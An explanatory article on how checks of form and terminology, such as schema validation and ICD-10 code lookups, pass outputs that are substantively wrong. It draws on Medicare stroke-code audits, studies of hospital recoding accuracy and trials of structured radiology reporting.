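# When checks for form and terminology pass outputs that are substantively wrong

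## What does a check on form or terminology test, and what does it leave untested?

Hospitals, insurers and software companies keep much of their information as structured data, which consists of codes, named fields and values of a fixed type. In a few milliseconds, a program can check that a date field contains a date, that no required field is empty and that a diagnosis code appears in the official list, but these checks don't establish that the patient has the disease. This limitation matters wherever people or machines act on the data without consulting the source material, and it applies whether a hospital clerk typed the code or an AI system generated it.

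American health care providers record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, a US version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Each code has three to seven characters. For example, I63.9 stands for a cerebral infarction (a stroke in which brain tissue dies for lack of blood) with no further detail. Coders translate clinicians' notes into these codes and must by law follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from CMS and NCHS, two agencies of the US health department. A structured report is a medical report, such as one on a scan or a tumour specimen, that a doctor writes by filling in a template with named fields.

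A large language model is an AI system that generates text one fragment at a time. When its output has to go into a database, developers usually ask for JSON, a plain-text format for objects, lists, numbers and strings. A JSON schema, according to JSON Schema's *What is a schema?*, declares which fields a program should expect and how it should represent their values. Developers can ask a model to follow the schema, or they can use constrained decoding, in which software blocks, as the model writes, every fragment that would break the schema. Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* describes constrained decoding as the only method that guarantees the output will follow the schema.

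A form check tests whether an output parses, contains the required fields and has values of the right type. A terminology check tests whether the output's codes or terms exist in an approved vocabulary and are allowed where they appear. The source record is the material the output is supposed to represent, such as a patient's chart, an image or a document. A content error is a statement that the source record or the facts do not support, or an omission that changes the meaning. An output is valid but wrong if it passes both checks and contains a content error.

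### From parsing to truth

There are more kinds of check than these two, and they differ mainly in the information someone must supply before running them.

| Layer: the output... | What the check needs besides the output | A failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| parses | The grammar of the format | A missing bracket |
| fits the schema | The schema | Text in a number field |
| uses existing terms | The current code list | An invented code |
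| is complete | A list of expected fields or facts | An empty diagnosis field |
| is plausible | Other values in the same data, general knowledge | Treatment dated before birth |
| agrees with the source record | The chart, image or document, and a reader who can interpret it | A diagnosis that the chart does not support |
| is true of the patient or the world | Evidence from outside the source record | A diagnosis that the doctor got wrong |

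Standard validators perform the kinds of checks in the upper rows. FHIR, for example, is a widely used standard for exchanging health data. According to HL7, which publishes it, validating a FHIR record means checking that it has no content beyond the specification, that each field has the right number of entries, that values are of the right type, that codes are valid, and that the record follows rules about which entries may occur together. A program can check all of this without consulting the patient's chart. The JSON Schema documentation notes that a schema cannot express certain relationships between data elements, so a complex format will probably need a second, "semantic" phase of validation in a general programming language. Despite the name, a rule relating one field to another still does not compare either field with the source.

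In *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework*, Kahn and colleagues (2016) sorted health data quality into conformance, completeness and plausibility. Conformance is agreement with definitions of format and structure. Completeness concerns how often values are present, "without reference to data values" (quoted in *Transforming Primary Care Data Into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*). Plausibility is "the believability or truthfulness of data values".

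Whether a plausibility check can establish that data are true depends on a second distinction in the same framework. Verification compares data with expectations drawn from the organisation's own data, while validation uses an accepted gold standard, which is often unavailable. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, a case study of juvenile justice data, points out that administrative records are typically the only documentation of their contents, so researchers are left to compare entries within one database. This can reveal contradictions and oddities, but it misses a wrong diagnosis that looks ordinary and contradicts no other entry. A 2024 scoping review, *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, accordingly lists correctness separately from conformance, completeness and plausibility.

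Even a comparison between two sources may not check the data against the patient's chart. *Design and Refinement of a Data Quality Assessment Workflow*, from a paediatric research network, includes a check for agreement with another source, but the network used it to compare successive data submissions and find unexpected changes in the number of records. This would not detect a diagnosis that was wrong in the same way in both submissions.

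*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural validity from task-specific correctness. A language model's output is structurally valid if it parses and conforms to the schema. It is correct for the task if it agrees with the source facts, the query results, the citations or the known right decision. Shapiro and colleagues write that runtime validation can reject malformed values but "cannot prove factual or procedural correctness".

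### A stroke in 2019

Take an invented case. In November 2026 a patient comes to a clinic about knee pain, and the clinician writes in the note: "stroke in 2019, no deficit". The structured record of the visit comes out like this:

`{"visit_date": "2026-11-09", "setting": "clinic", "diagnoses": ["M25.569", "I63.9"]}`

M25.569 is a code for knee pain. I63.9 asserts a current stroke, which the patient does not have.

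The record parses and fits a schema that calls for a date, a setting and a list of strings. CMS and NCHS allow only codes with their full number of characters, so the terminology check would reject the bare category I63, but it accepts I63.9, which is complete and on the list. The record also passes the completeness check because every expected field has a value.

Whether this record fails a plausibility check depends on which rules have been written. A general-purpose rule would pass it, because adults do have strokes and the date falls after the patient's birth. But a programmer who anticipated this mistake could flag every I63 code from a clinic. McLaren Health Plan's *Cerebral Infarction Coding Guidelines* (2025) instructs coders not to use the I63 codes in an outpatient setting. Plausibility is therefore the earliest layer at which this record can fail, but only if someone has written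 that rule. The rule is also rough. McLaren's own example of a correct I63 code is a patient in an emergency room whose brain imaging has confirmed an infarction, and insurers generally count an emergency visit without admission as outpatient care. The rule also wouldn't apply if the same old stroke appeared in the record of a hospital stay for a broken hip.

Comparing the code with the note does not depend on such luck, because anyone who reads "2019" and "no deficit" can see that I63.9 is wrong, in a clinic or on a ward. CMS and NCHS tell outpatient coders not to code conditions that were previously treated and no longer exist. They reserve category I69, the codes for the after-effects of stroke, for patients with neurological deficits. That leaves Z86.73, personal history of a transient ischaemic attack or cerebral infarction, which a coder may add if the history bears on current care.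 HCC Buddy's *Stroke Sequelae in V28* (2026), a vendor's guide for coders, distinguishes the codes in the same way and cites a federal audit report on acute stroke codes.

The code list itself would not expose the mistake if the record carried both I63.9, for a current stroke, and Z86.73, for a past one. In the copy of the list that Skyscape distributes, Z86.73 appears under I63 in an "Excludes 2" note. CMS and NCHS define this type of note to mean that a patient may have both conditions at the same time, so a rule that followed the list would accept the pair. The rule should accept it, because some people who have had one stroke have another.

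Omissions are even harder to catch without the note. If someone deletes I63.9 from the record without replacing it, the diagnosis list still contains a valid code for knee pain. The completeness check passes because it tests whether the field has a value. If the old stroke matters to the patient's treatment, nothing in the record shows that important information is missing.

### Why a stricter form check does not help

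The reason is general. If a right output and a wrong output look the same to a check, the check cannot separate them.

A check on form or terminology applies fixed rules to the output without using the source record, but whether the output is correct depends on both. Suppose the code I63.9 is assigned to one patient whose scan has just confirmed an infarction and to another who had a stroke in 2019. The code is right for the first patient and wrong for the second. Because the output is the same in both cases, the check must pass both or reject both.

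A check also can't distinguish between outputs that differ only in ways it doesn't measure. I63.9 and Z86.73 are different codes, but both pass a check that tests only whether the output is a string on the list.

A check's detection rate is the share of content errors it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags. Among outputs that the check cannot distinguish, the two rates must be equal, so it does no better than flagging items at random equally often. This also holds for a randomized check, because a wrong item and a right one then have the same chance of being flagged.

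Tightening the schema helps only where it removes values that are never right. If a developer restricts the diagnosis field to codes on the official list, the output can no longer contain invented codes, but it can still contain a real code that is wrong for the patient. Free-text fields are looser still. In an example from Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Gemini models, a model extracts a cookie recipe, and the schema requires each ingredient's quantity to be a string. The source text calls for two and a quarter cups of flour, but the schema would also accept "nine cups".

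The check needs more information to catch the error. The clinic rule for I63 codes partly worked because it used the setting of the visit as well as the code. A cross-source rule, which compares an output with separately recorded data about the same case, could go further by looking for a hospital admission around the date of the alleged stroke. Either input can help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, though neither is as conclusive as reading the note.

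*Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* (2026) reports thousands of automatic checks on converted research data, with a pass rate of 98% overall and 100% for completeness and plausibility. These results are good evidence that the conversion produced well-formed tables with values in logical ranges, but they don't show how many of the diagnoses are correct.

### What form checks are good for

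Software still needs form checks, because the same facts about a person can take many shapes in JSON and a receiving program needs a predictable one. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) lists filling databases and communication between AI agents among the uses for guaranteed structure, the latter because one agent's output becomes the next agent's formatted input. A malformed record at that point can stop the process or send a value to the wrong place.

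They also catch real failures with little effort. Nearly a third of the rows in Shapiro and colleagues' benchmark failed the schema. PCORnet, a US network that makes health records from many institutions available for research, began with 13 rules. *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)* describes seven on conformance, four on completeness and two on plausibility. They detect problems such as missing tables and fields of the wrong type or length. These problems matter because researchers can't use even accurate diagnoses if they can't find the diagnosis table. *Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®* (2025) reports that the set later grew from 36 checks to 46, while the median number of exceptions fell over time.

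Shapiro and colleagues call schema validity an "admission control", which seems about right, because an application that validates its input can refuse a malformed object, ask the model to try again or send the case to a person. They argue, without having measured it, that the damaging failure is usually a well-formed but wrong object rather than a string that will not parse, because the object looks complete and so gets further into an organisation than a crash would.

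### Unfaithful to the source, or faithful to a wrong one

The last two rows of the table can have different answers, because a code can match the chart and still be false of the patient. Suppose the clinician wrote "stroke in 2019" because the patient said so, but the episode was really a severe migraine. A coder who enters Z86.73 has made no mistake. Under the rules of CMS and NCHS, the provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient, and the coder does not test the clinical criteria behind it. The coder must ask the provider if entries in the chart conflict, but here none do. Only evidence from outside the chart, such as an old brain scan, could reveal the error.

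The code I63.9 could also be correct by accident, if the patient at the clinic is having a second stroke that nobody has noticed. An auditor with the chart would still be right to reject the code, because nothing in the chart supports it.

A hospital inpatient's diagnosis code can be correct under the coding rules even though nobody has confirmed the disease. When the diagnosis at discharge is still "probable" or "suspected", CMS and NCHS tell the coder to code it as if it were established, which they forbid for outpatients. A researcher who takes such a code for a confirmed diagnosis is therefore assuming more than the coder recorded.

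The distinction also limits what any measurement of accuracy can show. Researchers score outputs against a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. If they build that standard from the chart, they measure how closely the outputs match the chart, and an output that repeats a mistake in the chart counts as correct.

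## How often are valid diagnosis codes wrong when an auditor reads the record?

Coding an old stroke as a new one is a common mistake in American billing data. Federal auditors looked for the records behind 97 stroke codes that doctors' offices had submitted but no hospital had reported, and found no record that supported its code. Errors are far less common in ordinary samples of hospital records, where reviewers in three studies disagreed with the main diagnosis code in roughly 7% to 50% of cases.

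### How a diagnosis code raises a payment

Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Some members are covered by private insurers through a programme called Medicare Advantage. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays these insurers a monthly sum for each member, whatever the member's care ends up costing. *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), puts these payments at $494 billion in 2024, or 44% of all Medicare spending.

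CMS pays insurers more for members it expects to need more care, and it identifies those members from diagnosis codes. A doctor's practice sends the codes for a visit to the insurer, which passes them to CMS. CMS sorts the codes into Hierarchical Condition Categories, which are groups of diseases with similar severity and cost. Each category in the payment model has a number. CMS adds the numbers for a member's categories, age and sex to get a risk score, then multiplies the insurer's base rate by that score. Diagnoses from one calendar year determine payments for the whole of the next.

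Many codes don't affect this sum. Some belong to no paying category, and when a member has several related diseases, only the most severe category counts. But an acute stroke code belongs to a paying category, while the code for a history of stroke does not. Among the members in the 2026 audit, the acute code was worth an average of almost $2,000 a year.

Traditional Medicare pays hospitals a set price for each stay, based on the diagnosis-related group that software assigns to it. A secondary diagnosis that counts as a "major complication or comorbidity" can move the stay into a more expensive group.

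Both systems give someone a financial reason to record more diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report to Congress, estimates that Medicare will spend 14%, or $76 billion, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes the difference to favourable selection (members cost less than their scores predict) and coding intensity (insurers report more diagnoses for comparable people). The size of the coding effect is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts it at only 1.5–2%.

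Neither estimate is an error rate, because an insurer can raise its scores by reporting true diagnoses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have no reason to enter. But whistleblowers have accused two of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations of submitting inaccurate diagnoses that made their members look sicker than they were. HHS OIG (2026) describes two settlements with these organisations, worth $674 million in total.

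### What the automatic filters test

CMS filters the codes that insurers send before it calculates the scores. In a 2015 memo, CMS defined filtering as using procedure codes to decide whether a visit record is an acceptable source of diagnoses. For hospital inpatients it uses the type of bill instead. A diagnosis from an eligible kind of visit therefore passes the filter even if the doctor's notes don't support it.

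Hospital claims in traditional Medicare go through a more elaborate program, the Medicare Code Editor. CMS updates it every year, most recently in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026). CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) lists the editor's tests. The editor looks up every code in a table of valid codes and returns the claim if a code isn't there. It flags diagnoses that conflict with the patient's age, such as an enlarged prostate in a five-year-old or a birth by a 78-year-old. It also flags claims that give a family history of a disease as the main reason for a stay or list the same diagnosis twice.

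These are terminology checks with some plausibility rules added. The editor receives the patient's age, sex, discharge status and discharge date, and the diagnosis and procedure codes, but nothing from the chart. The program that then sets the payment group checks even less, since its logic, according to CMS, "assumes that this information is accurate". Neither program would flag a stroke code for a 75-year-old, even if the chart doesn't support it.

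### The audit of stroke codes

HHS OIG began with 95 acute stroke codes that it considered prone to misuse. It searched the 2020 data for Medicare Advantage members for whom a doctor had recorded one of these codes on one to five dates, but who had no acute stroke code on any inpatient or outpatient hospital record that year. This combination is unusual because an acute stroke is an emergency that needs hospital treatment. The search found 240,401 members in plans run by 554 organisations, and those organisations had received $477 million for the codes in 2021.

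The auditors drew a random sample of 100, stratified by payment size, from this group. Three turned out to belong to other kinds of plan, which left 97. The auditors asked the insurers for the medical record of the visit behind each code. The insurers provided 93 and could not find the other four.

Certified senior coders at an outside contractor then read the records. If the first coder found support for the diagnosis, the contractor accepted it. If not, a second coder reviewed the record independently. The contractor rejected the diagnosis if neither coder found support, and a supervisor decided if they disagreed. Either coder could also refer a case to the supervisor or consult a physician. The procedure favoured the insurers, because one coder could accept a diagnosis but could not reject it alone.

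Even so, the contractor accepted none of the 93. In 68 cases the record showed that the patient had once had a stroke but was not having one during the visit. One of these closely resembles the invented case of the knee patient. The doctor had listed an April 2019 stroke under past medical history, and CMS's systems held a hospital record of an acute stroke from that year.

In another 22 cases the record did not support an acute stroke diagnosis. Of the last three records, one was illegible and another was signed by a pharmacist, whom CMS does not accept as a source of diagnoses. The third showed that the patient had weakness on the left side from an old stroke, and the correct code would have earned the insurer more than the wrong one did.

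HHS OIG estimated from the sample that CMS had overpaid by $462 million, about 97% of what it had paid for these codes. The lower limit of the estimate's 90% confidence interval was $442 million.

Of the 63 insurers whose codes were sampled, 59 told the auditors they used some technique to prevent wrong stroke codes, and 25 had procedures for finding and correcting them. The insurer in the April 2019 case taught its doctors the difference between an acute stroke and a history of stroke. It also compared a sample of codes with the records each year, but did not choose the sample to target stroke codes.

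CMS officials told the auditors that they give insurers no guidance on diagnostic coding and that insurers are responsible for its accuracy. CMS does audit medical records after payment, through Risk Adjustment Data Validation, but it does not design those audits to find every wrong code. HHS OIG recommended stopping this error before payment, for instance by filtering for stroke codes with no supporting hospital record. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, but pointed to its expanded audits and a new payment model. HHS OIG replied that 91 of the 95 codes still count in that model. Its web page for the audit lists the recommendation as open, with an update due in late November 2026.

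### Earlier audits and the toolkit

By September 2025, the inspector general had issued 34 audit reports on individual insurers that covered diagnosis codes considered at high risk of being wrong. In these audits, the medical records did not support 1,146 of 1,185 acute stroke diagnoses, or 97%.

Codes for other diagnoses also often lack support in the record when auditors choose them in a similar way. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), a law firm's account, describes an audit of 30 Humana cases in each of eight categories, including heart attack, embolism, sepsis and four cancers. The records did not adequately support 218 of the 240 codes. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* reports the same problem with 252 of 300 codes at another insurer, Priority Health, which disputed some of the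 findings.

In December 2023 the HHS inspector general (OIG) published its search methods, including the database queries, in a *Toolkit* so that insurers could run them on their own data. By then its auditors had found about 70% of the high-risk codes they reviewed to be unsupported, and for some diagnoses the figure was consistently above 90%. Insurers usually objected to the audit methods and recommendations but generally did not dispute the findings about the codes.

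According to Sidley's *HHS-OIG Releases Medicare Advantage Toolkit to Guide Internal Auditing* (2024), the auditors developed their queries by first isolating the codes that affect payment and then asking clinicians what else in the data might suggest that a code was wrong. They turned the answers into rules that check a diagnosis code against other sources of data. Journal of AHIMA's *Properly Documenting High-Risk Diagnoses* lists several of these rules from the audits. One flags patients diagnosed with an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, who have no prescription for a blood thinner. Another flags patients diagnosed with lung, breast or colon cancer who had no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months of the diagnosis.

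One group of errors in the toolkit is purely clerical. In the older ICD-9 code set, 250.00 meant diabetes and 205.00 meant a form of acute leukaemia. A clerk who swapped two digits could record a diabetic patient as having leukaemia, and a check against the code list would accept the error because both codes are valid. The same can happen with the current codes, where swapping the first two digits of I63.9, the stroke code, gives I36.9, a heart valve disorder.

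Journal of AHIMA reports that the auditors compiled 832 such scenarios. To find likely cases, they searched for patients with several entries for one condition and a single entry for an unrelated condition whose code could be a mistyped version of the first condition's code. This search would flag someone with ten visits coded as diabetes and one as leukaemia, but it would miss a patient whose only diabetes visit had the typing error.

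### A sample chosen because it looked wrong

For the stroke audit, the auditors selected records that already looked wrong, and the result shows that their suspicion was justified. It doesn't follow that nearly all stroke codes, let alone nearly all diagnosis codes, are false.

The audit gives a rough lower bound on the error rate for stroke codes. In 2020, 773,999 Medicare Advantage members had an acute stroke code on some doctor's or hospital record, and the 240,401 suspicious cases make up 31% of them. If almost none of the suspicious codes have support, as the sample suggests, then nearly a third of these members had a stroke code that the doctor's record did not support, even if every other stroke code was correct. That rate is very high, but stroke is prone to a well-known coding error, so the rate is weak evidence about codes for asthma or a broken wrist.

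The auditors also read only the record of the visit that had produced the code. In CMS's own audits, an insurer may submit several records to support a diagnosis. Insurers could not do that here, and HHS OIG calls the overpayments "potential" because another record might have supported the stroke. This seems unlikely to have mattered much for the 68 patients whose doctors described a past stroke, though a patient could have had a second stroke that year. It matters more for the four missing records and the illegible one, where the auditors established only that nobody could produce the evidence.

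GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that CMS estimated the whole programme's improper payments for fiscal 2025 at $23.7 billion, or 6.1% of spending. That figure is a share of dollars, and most of a member's payment does not depend on any single code, so it can't serve as an error rate for codes either.

### Ordinary hospital records

Recoding studies come closer to showing how often valid codes are wrong. Researchers take a random sample of records, have experts code them again and compare the two sets of codes.

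Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, checked the principal diagnosis codes for 445 discharges from a Malaysian teaching hospital in 2023. A medical officer with coding experience and a certified expert agreed on a code for each diagnosis without seeing the hospital's code, and a third expert settled disagreements. The hospital's coders had chosen the identical code in 340 cases (76.4%).

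Coding accuracy depended most on what the doctor had written. When the discharge summary stated a principal diagnosis in full clinical terms, the coders got 319 of 392 right. When the diagnosis was missing, illegible, abbreviated or as vague as "fever", they got 21 of 53 right. The coders' education and years of service made no significant difference, but only four coders had handled all the records, too few to settle the question. Records coded within three days of discharge were more accurate than later ones (79% against 69%), though this may be only because difficult cases take longer to code.

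Azzeri and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Burns and colleagues, which found a median accuracy of 83.2% across earlier studies, with a range from 50.5% to 97.8%. *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* (Zafirah, Nur and colleagues, 2018) is at the lower end of such results. It examined 464 records from a Malaysian teaching hospital in 2013. An independent coder with more than 30 years' experience disagreed with the principal diagnosis in 231 of them (49.8%). Including secondary diagnoses and procedures, 415 records had at least one error, and the corrections changed the payment group for 307.

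A much larger audit in Greece had different results. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* (Platis, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) covers 133,922 hospital cases from Crete, from the first year in which the region's hospitals used a new payment system. The auditors changed codes in 21.76% of cases, but only 6.7% moved to another payment group. Among stays longer than one day, which tend to be more complicated, the figures were 42.99% and 12.35%. The auditors changed the principal diagnosis in only 6.61% of all cases. Most of the errors were omitted secondary diagnoses and procedures, or codes that were too general.

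Payment groups are coarse, so many different sets of codes lead to the same one. A hospital administrator could reasonably take some comfort from the 6.7%, but it shouldn't reassure a researcher who wants to know how many patients also had kidney disease, because that count depends on the missing secondary diagnoses.

### Why the rates cannot be lined up

These studies measured different things, so their results do not show that coding is better in Crete than in Malaysia, or that hospital coders do better than American doctors' offices.

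| Study | Records | What the reviewers read | Could they see the original code? | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, stroke audit | Doctors' stroke codes with no hospital match | The record of that visit | Yes | No support for the paying category |
| Azzeri and colleagues | Random sample from four departments | The discharge summary | No | Any difference in the principal diagnosis code |
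| Zafirah and colleagues | Random sample from four disciplines | The full case notes | Not stated | Any difference, reported for each type of code |
| Platis and colleagues | Random sample from every hospital in the region | The patient's file | Yes, on the same screen | Any code that needed changing |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as a wrong record. In the data of Zafirah and colleagues, the principal diagnosis code is wrong in 50% of records, and at least one code is wrong in 89%. When any wrong code counts, a patient with ten codes has more chances of an error than a patient with two.

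The error rate also depends on how strictly auditors judge the codes. Azzeri and colleagues required the identical code, so they counted a slightly less specific code for the right disease as an error. The stroke auditors tested only whether the record supported the payment category, so they would have passed a code that named the wrong artery if the patient had really had a stroke.

Reviewers also had different evidence and treated missing evidence differently. In Crete, the auditors found 26% of cases fully correct and counted 22% as errors. They placed the other 52% in a middle class, "observations", which covers incomplete files and missing documents. They marked 29% of cases as having an incomplete file. If they had counted every "observations" case as an error, as HHS OIG did with the records that insurers could not find, the error rate would have been 74%.

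A reviewer who can see the original code may accept a defensible choice that they would not have made themselves. Blinding the reviewer removes that influence, but honest differences of opinion then count as errors. Zafirah and colleagues treated the senior coder's version as correct whenever it differed from the hospital's, provided that experts in the payment system approved it. In some of the 231 disagreements, therefore, two competent people may have read an ambiguous chart differently.

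The American audits also check only codes that insurers submitted and were paid for, so they can find a false diagnosis but not a real stroke that nobody coded. The Greek auditors read whole files and found mainly omissions, and many of their corrections moved the case to a more expensive group. A payment system can therefore overpay for false codes and also underpay hospitals when codes are missing.

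### Undocumented codes and doubtful diagnoses

So far, "wrong" has mostly meant that the code doesn't match what the doctor wrote. Auditors check for this with coding validation. Clinical validation checks whether the patient's symptoms and test results support what the doctor wrote.

The two checks need different reviewers. A trained coder can do the first with the chart and the rule book. The second needs someone who can judge whether the findings amount to the disease, which is not the coder's job. Suppose a physician writes "severe malnutrition" in the chart of a patient who is eating well and has lost no weight. The coder should enter E43, the code for severe malnutrition. A coding audit should pass that code, but a clinical reviewer should reject it.

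HHS OIG's *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020) is close to this second kind of audit. Severe malnutrition counts as a major complication, so it can raise the price of a hospital stay. The audit covered the 224,175 claims from fiscal years 2016 and 2017 in which it was the only major complication and deleting it would change the payment group. An independent contractor reviewed a random sample of 200 and found 27 correct and 173 wrong. Nine of the errors did not affect payment, and the $1 billion estimate in the title is based on the other 164.

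The auditors write that the records for those 164 claims had no evidence that the malnutrition was severe or that it affected the patient's care. In both of the cases they describe, the code contradicted the physician's diagnosis, so a coding audit would have caught the error without a clinical review. One physician had written "non-severe". The other had diagnosed moderate malnutrition in a patient who had lost 7.5% of body weight in a month, and the auditors agreed with that diagnosis. The report does not show how many of the 173 errors were of this kind and how many involved a physician who wrote "severe" without sufficient grounds.

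CMS agreed with the recommendations but noted that the sum was less than 0.5% of its payments for inpatient care in those years. The inspector general answered that 82% of the reviewed claims were wrong. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of all inpatient spending, while the second is a share of claims in which a single code affected the payment.

The stroke audit also contains a borderline case. One doctor had recorded a diagnosis of stroke, with no treatment plan, and told the patient to come back in 12 months. The reviewer rejected the code because a patient with an acute stroke would have gone to the emergency room. The reviewer was surely right about the patient, but inferred this from the care given. CMS and NCHS tell coders to use the default code when a doctor names a condition without further detail, and the default for "stroke" is I63.9. A coder who had only that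 word could have followed the rules and still assigned a code that the reviewer rejected.

Hospital coders face a similar conflict when they code a "probable" diagnosis as established. ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems* warns that auditors may challenge such a code, even though the guidelines require it, if the record never confirms the disease.

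## Do structured medical reports make the content correct or only complete?

An auditor who compares a diagnosis code with the chart has to trust the chart, and parts of a modern chart are themselves forms that a doctor fills in. Hospitals introduced these forms partly to improve reports. The reports are more complete, often by a wide margin, but it is much less certain that they are more accurate. In the best-controlled experiment, they were slightly less accurate.

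Traditionally, a radiologist dictates a report in prose while looking at the images. The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) distinguishes two ways of adding structure. With a structured layout, the radiologist still writes the text, but under the fixed headings of a template or checklist. With structured content, the radiologist picks entries from drop-down menus or clickable decision trees, and software may turn the choices into sentences. Some templates have required fields, and some start out filled with normal findings, which the radiologist changes where the patient differs. Pathologists, who examine tissue, call their version a synoptic report, which lists items such as tumour type and size, each with a value.

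A template can make reports much more complete without making them much more accurate. *Structured Versus Non‐Structured Reporting of Inflammatory Bowel Disease Imaging*, another review, describes a comparison of 540 reports on 30 bowel scans. Reports written with a template covered an average of 14.6 of 15 key features, while the others covered 8.2. Nobel and colleagues list the same study as showing "minimal impact on accuracy".

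### A trial that supplied the diagnosis

Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, tested how well radiologists in training recorded findings they already knew. Thirty-four residents reported twice, four months apart, on the same 25 brain MRI scans of patients with suspected stroke. For each scan, the residents watched a video in which Johnson, a neuroradiologist, read the images and gave her interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the trial, *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*.

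All the residents dictated free text the first time. Four months later, 16 dictated again, while 18 used commercial software with menus of standard phrases. The menus included every feature the reports would be graded on.

Among the residents who switched to the software, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 88.7 out of 100 and completeness from 68.7 to 54.3. Among those who dictated both times, accuracy rose slightly from 91.4 to 92.4 and completeness from 67.8 to 71.7. Relative to this control group, the software lowered accuracy by about 4 points and completeness by about 18.

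Because the residents had just heard the correct interpretation, most of the loss must have occurred when they recorded the findings. The right phrase was in a menu, but the software didn't require the resident to open it. Residents complained most often that the software limited what they could report and took too much time.

Johnson graded the reports herself and could probably recognise the software's standard sentences. But she told her employer, Wake Forest University School of Medicine, that the result was "the opposite of what we expected", so a bias towards her expectations would have favoured the software. A more serious limit is that the trial tested only one product, whose maker no longer existed by the end of 2009, on residents who were much more used to dictation.

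Nobel and colleagues found 63 relevant articles published up to August 2020 and gave their highest evidence grade only to the two from this trial. Most of the others reported some improvement, but the hospitals had usually changed the content of their reports along with the format. Experts listed what a report on rectal cancer, for example, should contain, and then built a template around the list. The improvement could have come from the list, the template or both. In some cases, the experts who drew up the list may also have scored the reports.

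Two of the weaker studies in the review tested checklists for residents reading scans of injured patients. The checklist for neck scans reduced the number of missed findings other than fractures but made no difference to missed fractures. The one for facial scans did not make the reports more accurate.

### Errors between dictation and text

The report a radiologist signs can differ from what they dictated into speech-recognition software. Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, measured how often this happened after a children's hospital introduced structured templates. Two radiologists compared 644 randomly chosen reports with the audio recordings of the dictation. The baseline was an earlier sample of 311 reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, the department's standard templates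 at that time still required radiologists to dictate the content.

The share of reports with at least one non-grammatical error fell from 33% to 26%. Omissions that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence fell from 3.5% of reports to 1.2%. Template sentences that contradicted the radiologist's dictation fell from 3.9% to 0.8%.

That last result is a little surprising, since more template text should create more chances for contradiction. It may be because the department's staff spent 18 months building the templates and included only the positive and negative statements needed for diagnosis. An earlier study from the same hospital, which Nobel and colleagues also list, found that prefilled reports alone did not change the error rate.

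The study used the audio recording as its reference standard, so it could not detect misread images. If a radiologist overlooked a fracture and dictated "no fracture", the report counted as correct. The comparison also spans several years, during which other things in the department may have changed.

The same department audited whether its radiologists were using the templates, and all 223 audited reports followed the standard format, according to an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. A department can therefore get a perfect score on an audit of form even when a quarter of its reports contain an error that is more than grammatical.

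In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) tracked every word that senior radiologists at a Swiss hospital added to or deleted from 78,625 draft reports. In the findings section, the radiologists changed an average of 0.2 words per report in the two specialties that used templates and 2.0 in those that used prose.

The words supervisors changed most often were "left", "right", "one" and "none". The hospital's reports are in German, and speech-recognition software confuses *eine* ("one") with *keine* ("none"). By the study's counts, supervisors added one of the four words to the findings about twice per 100 reports in body imaging, which used templates, and about 13 times per 100 in neuroradiology, which used prose. Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that structured reporting does not affect these errors, but that is true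 only of their share of all corrections, not of their number.

Some of that gap probably reflects the specialties themselves, because neuroradiology supervisors also made more changes to the impression (the report's concluding section), where templates made no clear difference. The data also include only the errors that supervisors noticed, and supervisors may miss a wrong "normal" in a template because it reads well.

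### Where structure did improve accuracy

After gastric bypass surgery, a loop of bowel can slip through a gap in the surrounding tissue and lose its blood supply. Radiologists look for this internal hernia on CT scans. A Dutch hospital gave radiologists a template on which they marked ten signs of a hernia as present or absent and then gave an overall judgement on a five-point scale.

Ederveen, Nienhuijs and colleagues (2020), in *Structured CT reporting improves accuracy in diagnosing internal herniation*, compared 174 scans reported using a structured template with 289 earlier scans reported in free text. They checked the radiologists' conclusions against surgical findings for patients who had surgery within 90 days, and against 90 days of follow-up for the rest. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 93.1%. Radiologists detected about the same share of hernias as before (81% against 80%) but correctly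 called more of the hernia-free scans negative (95.8% against 88.6%).

The Dutch template contained diagnostic knowledge, which is probably why it helped and Johnson's software did not. Swollen veins, for example, were the most accurate single sign, but only 11% of the free-text reports mentioned them. Johnson's residents already had the diagnosis, so a form could not have helped them make it.

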